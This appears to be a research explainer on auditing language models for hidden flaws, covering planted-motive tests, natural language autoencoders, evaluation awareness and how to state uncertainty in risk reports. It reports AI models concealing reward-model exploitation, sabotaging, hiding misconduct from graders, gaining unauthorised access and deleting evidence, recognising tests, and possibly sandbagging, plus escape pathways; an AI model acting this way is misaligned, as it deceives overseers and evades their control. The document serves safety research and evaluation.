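In a planted-problem test, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The test can measure how well an audit finds unknown flaws, and its result reflects every step of the audit, from the choice of prompts to the wording of the final report.

### A model trained to please its graders

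Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. If the reward model has biases, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of exploiting such biases. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find the goal that connects these behaviors.

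*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. Four teams are too few for a precise success rate (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%), and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat the audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent agents would have a 43% chance of including at least one winner, so a 42% rate from a larger pool means that the agents tended to fail together or that pooling lost correct findings. The researchers developed the agents on this test, so the rates may be too optimistic.

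### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the test again in 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

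error = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers report quality as

variance explained = 1 − (average error) ÷ (average squared distance between activations and their mean)

A perfect NLA would score 1, and one that always guessed the average activation would score 0.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This brought the variance explained to 30–40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 60–80% by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

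As with an SAE, the missing 20–40% could include something rare and important. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a description is true. The researchers acknowledge that the imagined summaries introduced unknown biases.

### Finding the planted goal

The new auditing agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rates without training data come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

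| Auditor | Tools | Found the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Varied | 3 of 4 |
| One agent, 2025 | Chat, training-data search, interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many agents with pooled findings, 2025 | The same | 42% |
| One agent, 2026 | No training data, no NLA | Under 3% |
| One agent, 2026 | No training data, NLA | 12–15% |

(The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and software, so only rates from the same year are comparable.)

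The NLA made a large relative difference, but the agent still missed the motive in at least 85% of runs. Success required several steps to go right. In a typical successful run, the agent first got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then applied the NLA across the answer. One of the NLA's descriptions had to mention reward-model bias, and these mentions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The agent then had to recognise that this bias explained the model's other habits too.

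The grading may have helped a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause crediting it. They tuned the new rubric until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports, then froze it.

SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, without the invented documents. The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for reward-model bias itself. In the 2025 work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model and failed with one trained without the invented documents. An SAE trained on the flawed model's data may mainly be an elaborate way to search that data, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can't be sure of including the right data.

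The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. This advantage is fair because an auditor with access to a commercial model's weights could start from a copy too. But the verbalizer may be drawing on that knowledge as well as on the activation, so its descriptions are better evidence of what the model has learned than of what caused a particular answer.

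The choice of layer mattered too. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The earlier research had found no reward-model features in the later layers either. This is plausibly because the later activations represent what the model is about to write, such as a chocolate recipe, more than the reason for writing it.

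An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Claude Opus 4.6 also reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, although the same relative depth may not hold the same information in a different model. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) reduced the problem in Qwen3-8B by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. It detected concepts that were clearest in earlier layers better than before, and did about as well or better on their other tests. Since the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, training does little to encourage the verbalizer to mention information from the others unless it helps rebuild that one.

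Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. An NLA raised their success rate. The agents limited to pretraining documents often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA did not help them.

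### Other planted problems

Testing auditors on one planted motive can't show how they would do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any guess was right.

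With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and did not look inside the target. With the most successful version, which had the target continue raw text, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

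An audit's recall depends on the agent as well as the tool, because the agent may not use the evidence the tool finds. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the SAE's features led agents to ask about AI policy, and in one group of models they raised wins from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

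All 56 models have a planted flaw, so these success rates don't measure how often audits raise false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two benign models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. They tested a lighter version of the company's usual audit, in which an automated agent holds about 2,100 test conversations and a person reviews the results. The human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours.

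The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one report. The benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways, so the saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. The human auditor recovered the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and a model that disguised sabotage as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

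Planted flaws may also be easier for interpretability tools to find than natural ones. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied "Taboo" models, which researchers train to keep a word secret. It applied NLAs to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. The secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually some detail of the prompt, and is harder to pick out because any description of the activation is likely to mention other details of the prompt too.

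*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on natural behaviours. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each of 1,294 proposed edits like this one would change Gemma's behaviour. Opus did no better with descriptions from an NLA, an SAE or a similar tool than with the conversation alone, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

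The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow the tools to intervene on the model, and they chose behaviours whose causes can be tested by editing a prompt. So their result doesn't rule out that NLAs help with harder questions, but it is a reason not to assume that success on planted flaws will generalise.

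### What reconstruction can check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read, and that these errors did not become rarer with training. For example, one description of a rhyming couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. An auditor can catch such errors by reading the original text, but that check doesn't work for statements about what the model was planning or suspecting.

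The reconstructor provides a partial check. Deleting a statement from the description should make the reconstruction worse if the statement reflects something in the activation. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging a single statement.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this limit on one publicly available NLA. The reconstructor compared the NLA's description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the right description gave the better match in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy that differed in one false statement, the right description gave the better match only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points,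 that is barely distinguishable from guessing.

In the painkiller example, a description might mention a question about a drug, a worried parent and a plan to overstate the dose. Changing the last part to "a plan to give the correct dose" could leave the reconstruction almost as good, because the drug and the parent are enough to tell this activation from most others. The central criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

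The two halves of the NLA don't seem to rely on a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. The false statements in the descriptions are therefore probably real errors.

As a rule of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes in the descriptions more than specific details, because statements about themes were more often true. They also give more weight to a statement that recurs at several tokens, since true statements recurred more often than false ones. But a mistaken theme can recur too, because the same verbalizer writes every description and neighbouring activations share most of their context.

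Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final phase of training, in which a judge model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only what is in the text, so statements about the model's reasoning may not have improved as much. An auditor who estimated the error rate for uncheckable statements from the rate for checkable ones could then become overconfident.

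They also found that a better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLA's reconstructions kept improving, but it became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem.

### Two findings from the audit of Opus 4.6

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors investigated why early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

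The model seemed to have concluded from very little evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This check did not depend on the earlier stages being correct, because the training examples exist whether or not the NLA described the activations correctly. The prediction was also specific enough to be a useful test. Any large training set contains some mistakes, but translated prompts paired with untranslated answers are unlikely to turn up by coincidence. To confirm that the faulty examples caused the switching, the researchers could retrain the model without them.

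The auditors may not have needed the NLA to come up with the idea. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for possible causes. The faulty data was among the first three guesses in all 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and in 6 of 10 by Opus 4.5. The people who wrote the description already knew the answer, which may have made it easier to guess. Once the auditors had found the data, though, the source of the idea no longer mattered.

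In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other, of the kind Ameisen and colleagues developed. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than the features for the tool's result did.

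The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model meant to deceive the user, which matters more for safety. NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. That conclusion relies on the NLA finding no sign of deception at earlier tokens, and nobody knows how often an NLA would miss such a plan.

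To see how much a second method can add, suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the causes an NLA suggests are correct, and that a second method confirms 90% of the correct ones. If it also confirms 5% of the wrong ones, a confirmed cause is correct with probability

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

If the two methods share a flaw and the second confirms 60% of the wrong causes, the probability is only 0.60. NLAs and attribution graphs fall between these cases. They process activations very differently, and only the graph measures influence on the answer. But both depend on networks trained to reconstruct activations, so both can miss rare concepts. The researchers also applied them to the same conversation.

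Researchers can also test a description by using it to change the model's behaviour. In a toy experiment, the instructions told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than after steering with a random direction. The edit had only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it did not simply promote the words of the new answer. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

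### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

The audit also tested for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the scenario where a model can use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to do so without mentioning any suspicion. NLA descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

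To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model then checked each description for signs that the model regarded the situation as a test. If it found a sign in any of the 50, the researchers counted the whole conversation as showing test awareness.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

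Coding tests are best compared with real coding sessions. The measure flagged 2 of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Both were about designing evaluations, so the grader may have reacted to the topic. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise level, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 26% is clearly above that range, and 16% is just above it. An evaluation with a rate of 6% or 8% might be no different from ordinary coding.

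The rule that one token is enough also magnifies small error rates. If the NLA and grader wrongly flag 0.1% of tokens, and errors at different tokens are independent, the false-alarm rate for a conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That alone would account for the flagged coding sessions. If the 50 tokens were always either all wrong or all right, the rate would stay at 0.1%. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because tokens in the same conversation share much of their context.

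The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. That is good agreement for judging single descriptions, but it is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate this low. If each description had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, the grader would mark 78% of ordinary conversations as aware. The rates in real use are low, so its false-alarm rate per description must be much lower than 3%.

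The measure can also miss obvious awareness. In the blackmail test, the model openly said it suspected a test in more conversations than the measure flagged. The answers were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them. Even the tokens next to the open statement had descriptions with no sign of awareness.

Suppose signs of awareness are visible at 20 tokens in an answer of 3,000. A random sample of 50 tokens has about a 29% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling 200 tokens would raise that chance to 75%, but it would also require four times as much computation and, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 18%. The NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

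Nobody can observe directly whether a model regards a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect awareness. Steering the model towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

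These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but each result has another possible explanation. Steering adds a direction that represents being tested, so the NLA may partly be detecting the direction the researchers added. A realistic prompt also looks less like a benchmark question, so the NLA may be describing the style of the text. The researchers reduced this second problem by designing the grader to ignore descriptions that only cover format.

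Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, and the rate would change if they sampled a different number of tokens. They recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. The measure also can't show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, which an auditor needs to know before discounting a good test result.

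### NLAs in later audits

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. NLA descriptions referred to this line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

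In both cases, a person can confirm the misconduct by reading the record of the model's actions, and only the claim about motive depends on the NLA. Other findings have less outside support. At some points in Claude Opus 4.8's training, for example, NLA descriptions suggested that it was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.

Developers publish such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the interpretability examples in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 mostly involve questions where nobody can check the answer, and most come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

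## How to state the remaining uncertainty in a deployment or audit decision

System cards include caveats against relying too heavily on an interpretability finding. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how likely the overall conclusion is to be wrong and what would change it. Anthropic made an argument of this kind for its most capable models in August 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in October.

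### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The threat is that such a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including undermining safety research and escaping to computers outside the company's control.

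The report divides the risk from these pathways into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means it appears across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

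The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic supports most of the factors with a numbered claim and a verbal rating.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

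In claims 7 and 8, which cover what the sum leaves out, Anthropic argues that the eight pathways are a sufficient list and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the formula is true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Verbal ratings add to the difficulty. If "low" means 10% to one reader and 1% to another, the product of two low factors is 1% for the first reader and 0.01% for the second.

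Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Several other claims take the form "we would have seen this, and we did not". Claim 1 is the reason to believe "we would have seen this", so it has the same function as recall in Bayes' rule. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

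This dependence affects the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if Claim 1 is true, pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1% and 20% of the harm would get past the safeguards. If Claim 1 is false, the figures are 10% and 80%. An assessor who is 90% sure of Claim 1 might average each factor and multiply the averages:

1.9% × 26% ≈ 0.5%

But both factors are high in the same circumstances, so the assessor should multiply first and average afterwards:

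0.9 × (1% × 20%) + 0.1 × (10% × 80%) ≈ 1.0%

The first method gives half the correct figure. Over 80% of the correct figure comes from the case where Claim 1 is false, so better evidence for Claim 1 would reduce the risk estimate more than refining the other factors would.

Interpretability supports Claim 1, but the main evidence is that the models do badly on tests of covert skills, such as reasoning without writing it down and hiding what they are doing. A model that recognised those tests could do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz mentions evidence from natural language autoencoders as some reassurance that this isn't happening, but that evidence has the same limits as the awareness measure described in the previous section. Anthropic also relies on behavioural tests, monitoring and its experience with earlier models, so it would be wrong to present the conclusion as an interpretability result.

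Anthropic defines a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. It adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

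If Anthropic's methods would also have rated a more dangerous model "low", the rating is weak evidence of low risk, even if it happens to be correct.

Confidence based on models' limited capabilities also stops being justified as models improve. METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the same document in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research.

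In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR rated each claim separately for the clarity of its evidence, the rigour of its analysis and whether METR agreed. It rated the finding of no dangerous goals separately from the assessment's ability to detect such goals. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR rated its agreement with that claim as "uncertain" and found significant problems with the analysis.

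METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the assessment's sensitivity. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. None of that misbehaviour was severe, but it suggested that other problems had also gone unnoticed. METR judged that this weakened the case for three of the eight pathways, all of which relied on the assessment.

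Interpretability was one of four kinds of evidence in that assessment, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. METR did not rate it separately or list any specific problem with it. The review is therefore a reason to doubt the recall of the whole assessment, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed.

Other comments in the review show what a good statement should include. Anthropic had not specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. A scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, though Anthropic did a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also reported that none of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but five had first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic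 followed up with them. A reader who sees only "0 of 16" would be more confident than one who knows about the changed answers.

METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is independent of the alignment assessment, but it is also a null result, so its value depends on how well people look for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test in January. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in its first search, came across them in August, and discovered the incident only when it scanned them.

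### Making the claim exact

Suppose an auditor examines the painkiller chatbot and finds nothing wrong. "We found no safety problems" is too vague to evaluate because it doesn't specify which problems the auditor could have found. A better claim would be that version 4 of the chatbot has no hidden tendency to recommend more than the maximum safe dose in over 1 in 1,000 answers when adults ask about painkillers in English.

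The claim includes the version number so that the developer does not apply the result to a later model. It includes a frequency because the audit could not detect rarer tendencies, which would need a separate claim. It is limited to English because the auditor did not test other languages.

The auditor should then state whether the result is a finding or a null result. For a finding, readers most need the pipeline's precision, the causal tests the feature passed, and the stability of any circuit involved. For a null result, they need the pipeline's recall. A single audit often produces both, and giving both conclusions one confidence rating would be misleading. For example, the auditor might have found a feature that makes the chatbot recommend too high a dose of one brand, but nothing for any other brand.

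### Measuring the whole chain

Suppose the auditor runs the pipeline on 15 copies of the chatbot, each with a different planted tendency to give dangerous doses, and on 20 sound copies, without knowing which copies are which. These numbers are invented.

| Stage | Flawed copies passed on | Sound copies passed on |
|---|---|---|
| A feature behaves unusually on the test prompts | 14 of 15 | 12 of 20 |
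| Attribution links it to the dose | 13 of 14 | 5 of 12 |
| Intervention on new prompts confirms the link | 12 of 13 | 1 of 5 |

The pipeline found 12 of the 15 planted problems, a recall of 80%, and raised a false alarm on 1 of the 20 sound copies, or 5%.

Because the same copies went through every stage, each rate is conditional on the stage before it. Multiplying 14/15, 13/14 and 12/13 therefore gives 12/15 without assuming that the stages fail independently. The rates by stage are still worth reporting because they show where the pipeline lost each flaw and which stage to improve.

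Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the recall precisely. The exact binomial 95% interval runs from 52% to 96%. A pipeline with a true recall of 52% would find 12 or more of 15 flaws only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 96% would find 12 or fewer equally rarely.

The auditor should calculate this interval from the 12 out of 15, not from the separate stages. The lower limits for the three stages are 68%, 66% and 64%. Multiplying these gives 29%, which is much too pessimistic because it assumes that the test results were unusually good by luck at every stage.

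Repeating the audit on the same copies would not narrow the interval much. Ten runs on each copy would give 150 results but still cover only 15 flaws. Those flaws also provide less evidence if they are variations on three or four ideas, since a method that misses one variation will probably miss the others. The auditor should report the number of distinct flaws as well as the number of runs.

With 60 distinct flaws and the same recall, the interval would be about 68% to 89%. The auditor would have to find 59 out of 59 flaws to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%.

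### From recall to a probability

Suppose the auditor also judged, before the search, that there was a 10% chance of a hidden flaw of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a null result is

0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Replacing the recall of 80% with the two ends of its interval gives 0.5% and 5.3%.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since one false alarm in 20 sound models gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%. This hardly affects the null result, because the probability of a flaw would be only 2.9% even at a false-alarm rate of 25%. The uncertainty would matter much more if the pipeline had raised an alarm. The probability of a real flaw would be 64% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but could range from 26% to 99% across the interval. Auditors therefore need to test the pipeline on many sound models to support a finding, and on many flawed ones to support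 a null result.

Next, the auditor should work out what would change the decision. Suppose the developer has said in advance that it will release the chatbot only if the probability of a flaw is below 5%. With the other figures fixed, the probability reaches 5% if the recall falls to 55% or the prior rises to 20%. The best estimate of 2.3% meets the developer's condition, but the probability would be too high if the recall were near the bottom of its interval. The developer could test more planted flaws before release to estimate the recall more precisely.

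### Problems that nobody planted

The interval of 52% to 96% applies only to flaws like the 15 in the test. Natural flaws may be harder to find, as the audits in the previous section gave some reason to expect. If the pipeline's recall were half as high for natural flaws, at 40%, the probability of a flaw after a null result would be 6.6%. That is above the range of 0.5% to 5.3%, so reporting only that range would leave out one of the largest uncertainties.

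There is no standard way to convert recall on planted flaws into recall on natural ones, but an auditor can get some evidence about the latter from natural flaws that other people find. Suppose outside testers, working separately, find ten minor flaws in the chatbot, six of which the audit had already found. This suggests a recall of 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%. If the same recall applied to dangerous doses, the probability that the chatbot has this flaw after a null result would be 4.5%.

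The accuracy of the estimate depends on how independently the two groups find faults. If both mostly notice obvious faults, they will agree often and the recall will look too high. Minor faults may also be easier to find than a serious flaw that a model conceals. METR reasoned similarly, without the numbers, when it took the misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed as a sign that there was probably more.

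Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and identified three incidents. It later came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth in them. The first search had therefore caught three of the four incidents now known, and a more careful reading of the original transcripts would not have found the fourth.

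Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found all four incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but the 95% interval for recall runs from 40% to 100%. The researchers also knew about the four incidents when they designed the search, so they would have learned more by testing it on incidents they had not seen.

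An auditor can also reserve some tests that are never used to improve a model, as METR recommended to Anthropic. Otherwise, training may remove the problems those tests detect but leave similar ones in place, lowering the tests' recall without anyone noticing.

### A model paragraph

Here is how the auditor could report the result:

> The auditors found no hidden tendency in version 4 of the chatbot to recommend doses above the safe maximum in more than 1 in 1,000 answers to adults who ask about painkillers in English. The same audit found 12 of 15 planted tendencies of this kind (a recall of 80%, 95% interval 52–96%) and raised a false alarm on 1 of 20 sound models. The auditors put the probability of such a flaw at 10% before the audit and about 2% after it. The uncertainty in recall gives a range of 0.5% to 5%. All stages used the same dictionary, so they may share blind spots that the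 planted flaws did not reveal. If natural flaws are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the probability after the audit is about 7%. The auditors would withdraw their conclusion if further tests put the recall below 55%, or if anyone reproduced a dangerous answer and traced it to such a tendency.

A longer report would give the results by stage and the reasons for the 10% prior. It should also tell readers what evidence they cannot see, so they can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

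### Words, intervals, ratios and assumptions

The auditor could report the same result in several formats.

| Format | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "The risk is low" | Anyone can read it quickly | Readers attach different numbers to it |
| Probability with a range | "About 2%, range 0.5% to 5%" | It can be compared with a threshold | It depends on the auditor's prior |
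| Likelihood ratio | "The null result divides the odds of a flaw by about 5" | Readers can apply their own prior | Few readers are used to it |
| List of assumptions | "Natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones" | It shows what could overturn the result | It does not show how much each assumption matters |

Anthropic's ratings illustrate the problem with stating risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where a later section had "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). In August, it raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According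 to Mowshowitz, it also retroactively changed its February rating to "low". Without a definition of either term, outsiders can't tell whether these changes reflect a twofold or a hundredfold increase in risk.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the search itself should change someone's mind. For a null result,

likelihood ratio = (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The odds of a flaw after the search are the odds before it multiplied by this number. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.21 gives odds of 0.023, or a probability of about 2.3%. A regulator who started at 30% would end at 8.3%, and a developer who started at 1% would end at 0.2%. They would still disagree about how likely the chatbot is to have a flaw, but they could agree on how much the audit had changed the odds. Across the recall interval, the null result divides the odds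 by between 2 and 22.

This format is especially useful when the auditor and the developer have different interests, because neither can make the search look more informative by choosing a convenient prior. The decision-maker still needs a probability, so the auditor should give both figures.

### Official guidance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, faced the same choice of formats in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty. EFSA asks its scientists to identify the sources of uncertainty in an assessment and give a probability or range for the combined effect of as many as possible. They then list the sources they could not quantify, so that readers know which assumptions the figure depends on.

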